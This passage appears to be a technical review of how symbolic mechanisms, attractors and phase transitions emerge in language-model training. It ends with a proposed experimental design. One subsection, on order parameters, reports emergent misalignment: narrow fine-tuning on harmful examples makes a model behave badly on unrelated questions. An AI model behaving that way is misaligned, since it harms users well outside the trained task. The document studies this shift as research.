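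If the rule is ABA and the unfinished example is "sun hat", the symbolic induction heads predict that A comes next, and the retrieval heads fetch A's value, "sun". This is similar to a variable in a computer program, whose name stays the same while its value changes.

The model depends on these heads. In an earlier version of the study, which used Llama3-70B, the researchers took each kind in turn and deleted heads one after another, starting with the highest scores. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero each time. When they deleted low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads are largely separate from the ordinary induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two scores across all heads.

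This mechanism meets two of the three conditions for symbolic structure reasonably well. The roles combine with new tokens according to a rule, and they mostly keep their identity when the tokens change. But the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about specific tokens, so the researchers describe the symbol processing as approximate. The third condition, discreteness, is harder to judge because the patches replace one role with the other, so they can't show whether a state halfway between A and B would push the model toward one role or produce an intermediate answer.

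Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models on three tasks, including analogies between words and between strings of letters. They found robust evidence for the same mechanisms in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, and less clear evidence in GPT-2. These pretrained models acquired most of their abilities by predicting text. The study examined them only after training, so the results don't show when the heads formed or whether they formed abruptly.

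A model can have the mechanism and still perform poorly. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families while adding solved examples to the prompt. The circuit was detectable and functional well before accuracy was high. Individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. A large gain in accuracy can therefore come from a stronger signal in an existing circuit, without any change to the weights.

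### Varied data instead of reward

Full-sized language models have complicated training histories, so it is hard to rule out every influence except text prediction. The small networks that Li and Webb trained avoid this problem, because they learned only the pattern game, from labels. Their symbolic mechanisms depended on how varied the training data were, as the flip rate (how often swapping the encoded rule swaps the answer) shows:

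| What they varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 prompts: about 0% | 100,000 prompts: 100% |
| Number of tokens, with two rules | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

With only 200 prompts, the networks memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules did solve new prompts, but not by a symbolic method. Adding rules while keeping the same 100 tokens changed the method, presumably because shortcuts based on token statistics no longer worked.

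The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that might help with symbols, one at a time. In one version, they replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two versions and averaged about 90% in the third. They then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and passes the whole input through a stack of ordinary layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed roughly 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

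The same pattern held in a task where the network must link things to their properties. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it has to answer "tall". A transformer and a multilayer perceptron both reached a flip rate of 100%, and training on less varied data again lowered the rate.

Transformers also develop symbolic methods, in stages, when trained on algebra problems in which each symbol's meaning changes from one problem to the next. They learn to copy the answer from an equation with the same two terms in reverse order, to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition), and to rule out answers that belong to a different set of elements. In the modular addition experiments, where each symbol always stood for the same number, networks learned to place the numbers on circles. Changing the symbols' meanings seems to make a fixed geometric layout less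 useful.

These results are strong evidence that networks can develop symbols without reward. They are also some of the better evidence that symbolic solutions can be attractors of training, at least when the data are varied enough, because runs with different seeds and even networks of different designs ended up passing the same test. The networks with small vocabularies switched to a symbolic method late, but even they did so without weight decay, which is the pressure that most directly favours efficient circuits in the theory of Varma and colleagues.

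The case is incomplete because Li and Webb did not test whether further training restores the symbolic solution after a trained network's weights are disturbed. It is also unclear whether the different designs apply the rule in the same way. A high flip rate shows that a network encodes the rule in a form that researchers can swap, but not how the network uses it, and Li and Webb leave open how the multilayer perceptron applies the rule.

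### Renamed actions in a planning puzzle

Convergence within a single answer differs from convergence during training, and the clearest example of it is in a reasoning model. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They used BlocksWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the standard puzzles.

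The renamed version replaces the names of the actions and of the facts about the blocks with unrelated words. "Attack" might mean pick up, and "feast" might mean unstack. The prompt still gives the complete rules, so the puzzle is logically the same, but QwQ-32B solved only 33%. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model of the same size, fell from 21% to zero.

Accuracy depended heavily on the new names, ranging from 5% to 48% across the main set of renamings, excluding one that used random strings. It was lowest with gardening words ("plant", "harvest", "nurture", "prune") and similarly low in an extra set built on reversible pairs such as "open" and "close". Names that suggest a coherent activity probably make it harder for the model to ignore their usual meanings. Accuracy with random strings was 65%, but the model recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the names back, so Kharlapenko and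 colleagues left this version out of their analysis of activations.

To measure how the model encoded an action, they averaged the model's activations wherever the action's name appeared within a short stretch of reasoning, across many puzzles. They then subtracted the average for all four actions, leaving what distinguishes each action from the others. They compared the resulting encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two encodings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

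As the model reasoned, its encoding of "attack" became substantially more similar to its encodings of the words that meant "pick up" in the other renamings. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, while successful answers typically ran to 15,000 or 20,000. In the deeper layers, encodings grouped by what an action did, regardless of its name.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that the similarity between different actions became increasingly negative, which they interpret as the model actively distinguishing them. Much of this follows from subtracting the average, which forces the four encodings to add up to zero. Assuming they have equal lengths, if an encoding's similarity to its own action's average rises to 0.6, its mean similarity to the other three must fall to −0.2. The convergence between matching actions is much better evidence.

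Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to cause this convergence. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, the base model's encodings converged almost as well, but slightly more slowly. The same happened in several other models, including another base model. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped reasoning text between models.

### Injecting the refined encodings

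If the converged encodings help the model, supplying them early should raise its accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues collected encodings from late in successful answers and mixed them into the activations of other answers between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention of an action, they combined two-thirds of the original activation with one-third of the collected encoding, then rescaled the result to the original activation's length.

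With the first renaming, this raised accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points, but that was the best result from four layers on about 100 puzzles, so luck may account for part of it. Averaged over 14 renamings, the best layers gained only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The effect was statistically significant in three conditions, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but several layers and two kinds of encoding had been tested. Encodings averaged over all the renamings tended to work better than those from the same renaming, which suggests that the useful part doesn't depend on the words.

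The control experiments give mixed support. Random vectors added at layer 20 did not help, and subtracting the refined encodings lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. But in a smaller exploratory test, injecting the wrong action's encoding in late layers helped about as much as injecting the right one. The model also stayed reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced the encodings of all the actions, so it must be able to recover much of the information from elsewhere in the text. The refined encodings probably contribute to the model's success, but giving them to the model early closes only a little of the gap between 33% and 96%.

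The encodings start from different places, because "attack" and "plant" have different meanings, and they end up close together. This convergence looks like an attractor of computation, but the surrounding text could also explain it. As an answer gets longer, more of that text describes the role of "attack" in the puzzle, and it might place each new encoding directly where it belongs. In that case, a disturbed encoding would have no tendency to return except through the text.

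To tell these apart, researchers would have to push an encoding away after it has converged and see whether it returns as the model continues. The experiments came close to this by subtracting the refined encodings, which pushed the activations away, but the researchers then measured whether the model solved the puzzle, not whether the encodings recovered. Even if the encodings had recovered, that would be evidence for an attractor in the model's computation, not in its training.

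### A landscape in an agent's choices

Reward has a much clearer role in an experiment on how agents choose their next step. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on two tasks. In one, the agent chooses which of eight kinds of safety test to run next, and in the other, it chooses which of twelve steps to take next when checking a physics solution. Each kind of test or step counts as a state, and the agent picks its next state by writing a letter.

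The agent earns a reward for each move and pays a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. If training finds the best possible compromise, the probability of moving from state i to state j is

T = Q · exp(R/β) / Z,

where Q is the original model's probability of this move, R is the reward for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all moves from state i add up to 1. With a large β, the agent behaves like the original model, and as β shrinks, it increasingly chooses the moves with the highest reward.

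Song and Zhu trained the agent in eight rounds, and each round took the previous round's model as its new reference. This has the same effect as lowering β, so that β in round 8 is one-eighth of its value in round 1. Suppose the original model chooses moves X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. With the values of β that Song and Zhu estimated for the safety task, the formula gives:

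| Round | β | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.14 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

The agent's preferences become strong, but at no point do they jump.

Song and Zhu then asked whether the agent moves as if on a landscape. They assigned each state a height, called its potential, so that the agent moves downhill more often than uphill. This isn't always possible. If the agent prefers going from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, no set of heights can explain all three preferences. The order parameter measures how well the heights work:

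r = correlation between (height of i − height of j) and ln(Tᵢⱼ/Tⱼᵢ),

taken over pairs of states. The logarithm compares how often the agent moves from i to j with how often it moves back. If the heights account perfectly for every such imbalance, r is 1.

In both tasks, r rose gradually over the eight rounds, reaching 0.78 in the safety task. Song and Zhu estimated the heights without using the rewards, but the estimates still largely matched the heights that the theory predicts from the rewards, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.61 in the two tasks. Training on the safety task had almost no effect on r in the physics task. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the agent choose its most probable moves more often, raised the reward but not r, so r measures something other than how decisive the agent is.

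Reward clearly causes the landscape here, but the reward's design largely guarantees this. It depended only on the state the agent moved to, so every state already had a value, which mathematically implies that r approaches 1 as β shrinks. Song and Zhu confirmed this by adding a bonus for moving one way around a circle of the eight states and a penalty for moving the other way. No set of heights can represent such a reward. Training still increased the agent's reward, but with the largest bonus, r was only 0.46 in round 8. Reward therefore organises the agent's choices to match its own structure, which is different from a general pull towards attractors.

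The agent also cannot stay in one state, because the rules forbid it from choosing the same state twice in a row. In the safety task, the most valuable state is worth 1. The best moves from there lead to two states worth 0.75 each, and the best move from either of those is back to the most valuable state. A fully trained agent would go back and forth indefinitely.

The main limitation for part 4 is that these states are behavioural. The researchers defined them in advance and made the agent name one each time, so they are discrete whatever happens inside the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the activations formed separate groups, changed gradually or hardly changed. The theory predicts smooth change at any β above zero.

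### Settling from layer to layer

Engineers can also build attractors of computation into a network. Equilibrium Reasoners repeat the same computation so that their activations settle toward a fixed point, and they solve over 99% of the difficult puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Settling can therefore be an effective way to solve puzzles with many interlocking constraints. But these networks are designed to settle, so we can't infer from them whether an ordinary language model learns to do the same.

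Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for something similar in ordinary language models by following activations from layer to layer. At each layer, they reduced the activations for all the tokens of a long document to two numbers. One is distinguishability, which is high if the document's average activation is far from that of other documents, relative to the spread among its own tokens. The other is the number of dimensions in use, calculated as

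1 / Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k. Four equal shares give 4, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.9.

As a document passes through the layers, these two numbers trace a path. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same small region early and stayed there. In 156 networks with random weights, most paths drifted towards one of two extremes, where either the tokens within a document or the documents themselves became nearly indistinguishable from one another.

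Song and colleagues tested whether paths in the central region come together by fitting an equation in which each step depends on the current position, the previous step and random noise. From this they calculated a contraction rate, which is positive if the gap between neighbouring paths shrinks. The rate was 0.011 per layer in the trained models and −0.022 in the random networks. Over 40 layers, the first rate would reduce a gap by about a third, and the second would more than double it. The contraction in trained models is therefore weak, and the random part of each step was typically larger than the systematic part.

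They then applied the method to 19 checkpoints from a single training run of Pythia-1.4B, an open model that learned only by predicting text. Three quantities changed early in training:

| Quantity | Up to step 256 | From step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deep-layer states in the central region | Almost zero, except before training | The vast majority |
| Influence of the previous step on the next | Strong | Close to zero |
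| Contraction rate | About zero | Positive, without a jump |

Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. The first two quantities change sharply, but there is no saved checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps, or about half a billion tokens. They also followed only one model size in training, so they couldn't check whether the change becomes sharper as models grow. The contraction rate, the quantity most relevant to attractors, shows no jump. To estimate it reliably, they had to combine neighbouring checkpoints, which would blur a sudden change.

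Before training, 89% of the deep-layer states were already in the central region, but the paths were still drifting and only happened to be passing through. The position of activations at a given layer is therefore not enough to identify an attractor, and the study needed the contraction rate to distinguish an attractor from passing drift.

Even the contraction rate is weak evidence about symbols or particular abilities. It describes two summary numbers, and two documents can have the same numbers while their activations are far apart. Distinguishability rises from layer to layer in the trained models, so different documents don't merge into a common state. The contraction also doesn't seem to depend on reward, since seven of the eight trained models had only been pretrained, and the eighth, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training, ended up in the same region as the others.

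## Measurements that would test the claim

Researchers can avoid several problems, including the gap between checkpoints that limited Song and colleagues, by choosing their measurements before training starts.

### Is the rise abrupt?

To test for abruptness, researchers need a continuous score, such as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. They should measure it at closely spaced checkpoints in at least ten runs with different seeds, and decide beforehand what counts as abrupt. One reasonable rule is that the score must go from 10% to 90% of its rise within 5% of the training steps up to that point. The gain counts as abrupt if most runs meet this rule and still do when checkpoints are twice as frequent, since the extra checkpoints could reveal a long climb.

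Plots can hide a sudden jump or make a gradual change look like one. If ten runs each jump within 100 steps, but at times spread over 2,000 steps, their average rises slowly, so researchers should align the curves at each run's jump before averaging them. A logarithmic time axis can make gradual change look sudden. The curve 1 − e^(−t/1000) rises fastest at the start, but on a logarithmic axis it looks like a plateau followed by a jump, because it reaches 1% at step 10, 10% at step 100, 63% at step 1,000 and nearly 100% at step 10,000.

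Change-point detection uses an algorithm, rather than judgement by eye, to find abrupt changes. A common version splits a series into segments with constant averages, and accepts a split if it reduces the squared error by more than a set penalty. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies such methods to a suitably continuous score, the gap in log-perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

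The most common error is to take a detected change point as proof of a jump. For the steadily rising series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, the squared error around a single average is 42. Using a separate average for each half reduces it to 10, although the series has no jump. Researchers should therefore check that a jump also fits better than a straight line or a slow curve, which they can't do well with few checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports a change point at step 256 of Pythia-410M, in a score based on probe accuracy across layers. It used 19 checkpoints, with the neighbouring ones at steps 128 and 512.

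### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

A smooth overall loss can conceal abrupt changes on particular examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and also by direction in weight space. Over a short interval, the change in an example's loss due to movement along one direction is roughly

slope of the loss along that direction × distance moved along it,

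plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and an example's loss has slopes of −2 and +1.5. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15, so the total falls by only 0.05. Following the directions separately reveals the larger change.

A test of the method used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying, since no group contained more than 51% carries. When the loss was also split by direction, one group contained 97% carries. About 36% of these groups changed most sharply after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

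That 36% may overstate the number of real jumps. The formula locates a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The method is best for finding candidates, which researchers can then test for abruptness on new examples. It also needs frequent measurements, here every 20 steps, which would take a lot of compute for large models.

### Which change comes first?

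Suppose a representation changes at step 5,300 and the ability appears at step 5,600. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would show neither change at step 5,000 and both at step 6,000, so their order would be unknown. For events 300 steps apart, this happens 70% of the time. In the other 30%, a checkpoint falls between the events and reveals their order, but it shows only that the gap was less than 2,000 steps. Checkpoints every 50 steps would put about six between the events.

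Researchers don't need checkpoints this dense for the whole run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) shows one way to find the right stretch. It tracks accuracy on subject–verb agreement together with the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, both changed greatly between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. That window is far too wide to show which changed first, but it ends about 1.4% of the way through the full run, so researchers could repeat this early part with many seeds and dense checkpoints using modest resources.

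Researchers also have to define the representational change and the capability gain in comparable ways. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared changes rather than levels, using the time shift that best aligned changes in effective rank with changes in accuracy. In small transformers trained on arithmetic and sorting, effective rank led in at least 75% of the hard cases. It lagged in Pythia-160M, and the results were mixed in Pythia-410M.

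### Does the change sharpen with size?

Finite-size scaling can distinguish a strict phase transition from abrupt learning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the jump's width, meaning the number of training steps it takes, is 400, 200 and 100 in networks of size N, 4N and 16N. Each fourfold increase in size halves the width, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/2) and shrinks to zero in an infinite network. Researchers can check this by training a network of size 64N, where the jump should take about 50 steps. Widths of 400, 390 and 410 steps in the first three networks would instead indicate a smooth crossover, which stays gradual at any size.

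Even the first result would not settle the matter, because training time is an awkward control parameter. If the three jumps came at steps 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000, each would last 10% as long as the training before it, and the larger networks might simply be learning faster. A physicist can hold the temperature fixed while a material settles and later reverse the change, but researchers can't hold the training step fixed while training continues, or run training backwards.

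In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the training epoch as an inverse temperature in a network that learns modular addition, assuming that the two are proportional. They acknowledge that 30 runs with different seeds are not equivalent to a physical system fluctuating in equilibrium. Differences between their runs peaked at epoch 118, but accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, so the location of the critical point depends on which measure is used to identify it.

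A better test varies something that can stay fixed while training settles. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varies the size of the learning step, and *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) varies the amount of added noise. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of a modular addition table that a small transformer trained on. They used the modulus, p, as the measure of size and trained 50 seeds at each setting. Their order parameter, m, was the logarithm of the ratio between the activations' variance in their five highest-variance directions and their variance in all other directions, averaged over the end of training.

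They summarised the seeds with a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets mean an average over seeds. As *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains for physical systems, curves of U for different sizes cross at a single point if there is a continuous transition. A first-order transition instead produces a deep minimum, and the absence of a crossing can indicate a smooth crossover.

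The curves crossed when the training share was about 39%. In a denser follow-up with larger moduli, they crossed at about 42% and agreed more closely. The peak variation between seeds also grew with p, and a power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off.

This is good evidence against a simple smooth crossover, but the moduli ranged only from 53 to 397, and Bi and colleagues compared the power law with only one formula that levels off. They also enlarged the task while keeping the network the same size. Like the earlier results on single attention layers, their result concerns the state networks reach by the end of training with a given amount of data, not the jump during a single run.

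### Coexistence and hysteresis

A first-order transition should also produce coexistence, meaning that close to the threshold, some settled runs are in one phase and some in the other, with fewer in between as the system grows. The Binder cumulant, U, is sensitive to this. If all runs have the same m, U is 0.67. If m is 1 in one run out of five and 0 in the rest, ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩ are both 0.2, so U is 1 − 0.2/(3 × 0.2²), or −0.67.

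Bi and colleagues found negative minima at their two largest moduli, which hints at a first-order transition. But the values of m at those moduli formed a single peak instead of two groups, so the researchers leave the type of transition open.

Researchers can easily mistake differences in timing for coexistence. Suppose every run makes the same smooth rise over 200 steps, but the starting points are spread evenly over 5,000 steps. At a typical step in that period, only about 4% of runs are partway up, and the rest form two distinct groups, those that haven't started rising and those that have finished. Two groups are evidence of coexistence only if they remain after training has settled.

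To test for hysteresis, researchers raise the control parameter in small steps, continuing from the previous weights each time, and then lower it again. If there is a first-order transition, the network should switch at different values on the way up and on the way down. If it switches at the same value both ways, or if the gap closes when each step gets more training, there is no sign of a first-order transition. The usual mistake is to sweep too fast, because a network that learns slowly will then lag in both directions, which also produces a gap.

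Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested half of such a loop, using L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, as the control parameter. A linear network with 170 weights learned two features in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When it started from weights that had learned only one feature under a stronger penalty, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second, and then did so abruptly. When it started from weights that had learned neither, it took more than 10,000 epochs.

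The delay grew exponentially with batch size divided by learning rate, as it should if random noise has to carry the weights over a barrier:

delay = τ₀ · e^(c × batch size / learning rate),

where τ₀ and c are constants. If τ₀ is 10 epochs and the delay is 100, halving the learning rate raises it to 1,000. Waiting long enough will therefore remove real hysteresis in a small noisy network, so researchers need to estimate the escape time as well as the gap.

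Ersoy and Wiesner show convincingly that a starting point can trap a network. But they trapped it deliberately, and the randomly started network was not trapped, so their result is weaker evidence about what delays ordinary grokking.

### Patching, blocking and inducing

Researchers can test whether a representation causes a capability gain by patching the later representation into the earlier model, preventing it from forming, or making it form early. The claim passes if the patch gives the earlier model the ability, preventing the representation delays or prevents the ability, and making the representation form early makes the ability appear earlier. It fails if the ability appears at the usual time without the representation.

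Blocking a representation tests whether it is necessary, while patching or inducing it tests whether it is sufficient, given the rest of the network. Truong and colleagues describe low spectral entropy as necessary for generalisation, though it was not sufficient in the network without attention. But they also report that mixing activations kept entropy from falling below the critical threshold and all ten runs still generalised, which casts doubt on whether low entropy is necessary.

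To test whether a representational change is necessary for a capability gain, researchers also have to intervene during training, as in the smeared-key experiment. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting an induction head from a finished model doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability.

A good way to test this is to fork a training run into several continuations from the same checkpoint, just before the jump, and change one factor in each. The experiment needs a control that disrupts training equally without targeting the representation, because almost any serious disturbance will delay learning.

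The most common error in patching is to copy the answer along with the representation. To avoid this, the donor activations should come from a prompt that shares the intermediate state but has a different answer. A failed patch is also hard to interpret, because the two checkpoints may encode the same state along different directions. The attention patching in Pythia did not have this problem, because an attention weight refers to the same tokens in both checkpoints.

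### Matched runs with and without reward

To isolate the effect of reward, researchers should start three kinds of training run from the same checkpoint, with the same problems in the same order. One learns from reward, one from correct answers, and one by imitating its own successful attempts (rejection sampling). Part 4 requires discrete, reusable states to form more reliably with reward than in either of the other two. If they form equally reliably in all three, reward isn't what drives the change.

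Researchers often compare models that differ in much more than the training signal, such as a finished reasoning model and its base model. Even in a controlled experiment, the more accurate model may have clearer states because it is more accurate. The comparison should therefore use checkpoints with equal accuracy and give every model identical text. Labels can also contain much more information than a reward of 0 or 1, so one version of the labelled run should train on answers to only as many problems as the reward run solves.

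The rejection-sampling run lacks the push away from failed answers that reward provides. If it develops the same states, that push isn't needed.

### Disturbing activations and weights

If a network has an attractor, its activations should return to it after a small disturbance. Researchers can test this by shifting activations part of the way from one state's average towards another's, then tracking them as the network continues to run. If the attractors are discrete, the activations should return to the first state after a small shift and settle at the other state after a shift past the boundary. If they stay where the shift leaves them, the network has a continuous attractor or none.

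In a transformer, researchers also have to block attention to everything before the disturbed token, because later tokens could otherwise use the original text to restore the state. A contraction rate like the one in Pythia-1.4B cannot replace this test.

To test whether the symbolic structure is an attractor of training, researchers add noise to the weights and resume training. If it is, the structure should return for many different noise samples. If accuracy recovers without the structure, training has led to a different solution.

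The disturbance must be large enough to destroy the structure. Barez and colleagues describe a useful check, which is to measure the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights. Runs forked late in training usually end up with no barrier of high loss between them, even if nothing specifically favours symbolic solutions. A stronger test is to start with a network that solves the task by a non-symbolic shortcut and check whether further training moves it to the symbolic solution.

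### Order parameters for emergent misalignment

Similar methods can track changes in a model's overall behavior. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured how the distribution of a model's answers changed during such fine-tuning. Their order parameters are plain-English questions about the answers, such as how aligned or verbose they are, and another language model scores the answers on each question. They calculated how much of the total change each order parameter captures.

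The behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, so dating the transition by that peak alone would place it too early. The method is useful for separating the part of a sudden change that concerns alignment from the part that concerns something harmless, such as length. But it measures outputs, so it can't show whether the representation reorganised. The term "phase transition" here means abrupt learning.

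### Forecasts made in advance

If an internal change comes before a behavioural one, it could give early warning of a new ability. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually work backwards from the finished model, as they did to find the progress measures for modular addition.

Truong and colleagues fitted their entropy formula to nine runs and predicted when the tenth would generalise, with an average error of about 3%. However, that error is for forecasts made at the last measurement before the network generalised. They measured every 200 steps, so predicting "at the next measurement" would have been off by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4% of the average run of 14,360 steps.

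Forecasts of which ability comes next have done worse. Billa looked at pairs of tasks that models of different sizes learned in opposite orders. Early effective rank predicted the right order in 26% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, and the local learning coefficient again gave no advance signal.

A more promising method measures behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared. They could then use that shift to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

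To register a forecast in advance, researchers would publish the measure, the formula and the definition of the ability before training reaches the predicted point. They would give a probability and a range of training steps, and compare the result with a simple baseline, such as the median time in earlier runs. They would also need to include runs that never gain the ability. Suppose a warning appears in all ten runs that gain the ability and in eight of ten that don't. Only 10 of the 18 warnings, or 56%, are right, but the warning would seem perfect to researchers who looked only at the runs that gained the ability.

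### One complete experiment

Testing the whole claim requires a task with known internal states that a program can check. One possibility is a shell game. Each prompt contains three boxes named with random nouns, the coin's starting box, a list of eight swaps and a question about where the coin ends up. The three states are the roles "first", "second" and "third" box, whatever the nouns are. The model must answer in one word, without written reasoning, so it can't store the state in text.

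Qwen2.5-1.5B is a suitable model because its family includes smaller and larger versions. Researchers would first teach it the answer format on problems with one swap. They would then start 20 runs with reward, 20 with rejection sampling and 20 with labels from that checkpoint, using problems with one to eight swaps. Each run would continue until accuracy on new eight-swap problems stayed at 90% for five measurements, or until it reached a fixed limit. Runs that reached the limit would count as failures and stay in the analysis.

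Every five steps, the researchers would measure two quantities on the same 1,000 problems. The first is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the better wrong one. The second is a grouping score for the activations just after the fourth swap, where the model doesn't yet have to give an answer. On half of the prompts, they would find the directions that best separate the three roles. On the other half, they would calculate

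G = average squared distance within a role / average squared distance between roles.

G is about 1 if the roles overlap completely and close to 0 if they form tight, separate groups. Five pilot runs would determine which layer to use.

The first causal test would fork the reward runs shortly before the jump. One branch would add a penalty that keeps G above 0.8, a second would apply an equally strong penalty to random groups of prompts, and a third would add a bonus that lowers G early. Another test would patch the state after the fourth swap from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, using donor prompts with different nouns and different remaining swaps.

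Researchers would fix thresholds like these before the first run:

| Part of the claim | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt capability | In at least 15 of 20 reward runs, the answer score makes 80% of its rise within 5% of the steps so far | Most runs climb for longer |
| Abrupt representation | G falls equally fast, and the two changes overlap in at least 15 runs | G drifts gradually, or changes at an unrelated time |
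| Causation | Patched roles determine most answers, the targeted penalty delays the jump more than the random one, and the bonus brings it forward | The jump comes on schedule while G stays high |
| Reward | At equal accuracy, G is clearly lower with reward than in both other kinds of run | Either of the others reaches the same G |
| Attractors | Shifted activations return with the earlier text blocked, and G falls again after noise in the weights has raised it above 0.8 | The shift persists, or accuracy recovers while G stays high |

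Testing for a strict phase transition would need a separate set of 640 runs. The control parameter could be the share of one-swap and two-swap problems in the training data, with eight values, four model sizes and 20 seeds for each combination. If the transition is strict, the threshold should narrow as model size increases. Sweeping the share up and down would test for hysteresis. Because the Qwen models also differ in depth and pretraining, the researchers should repeat the size comparison in small transformers that differ only in width.

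The same experiment could test whether the jump can be predicted from G in advance. After ten reward runs, the researchers would publish a formula that predicts the step of the jump from the early values of G. They would apply it to the other ten runs while those were still on the plateau, and compare its errors with those from always predicting the median jump step of the first ten.
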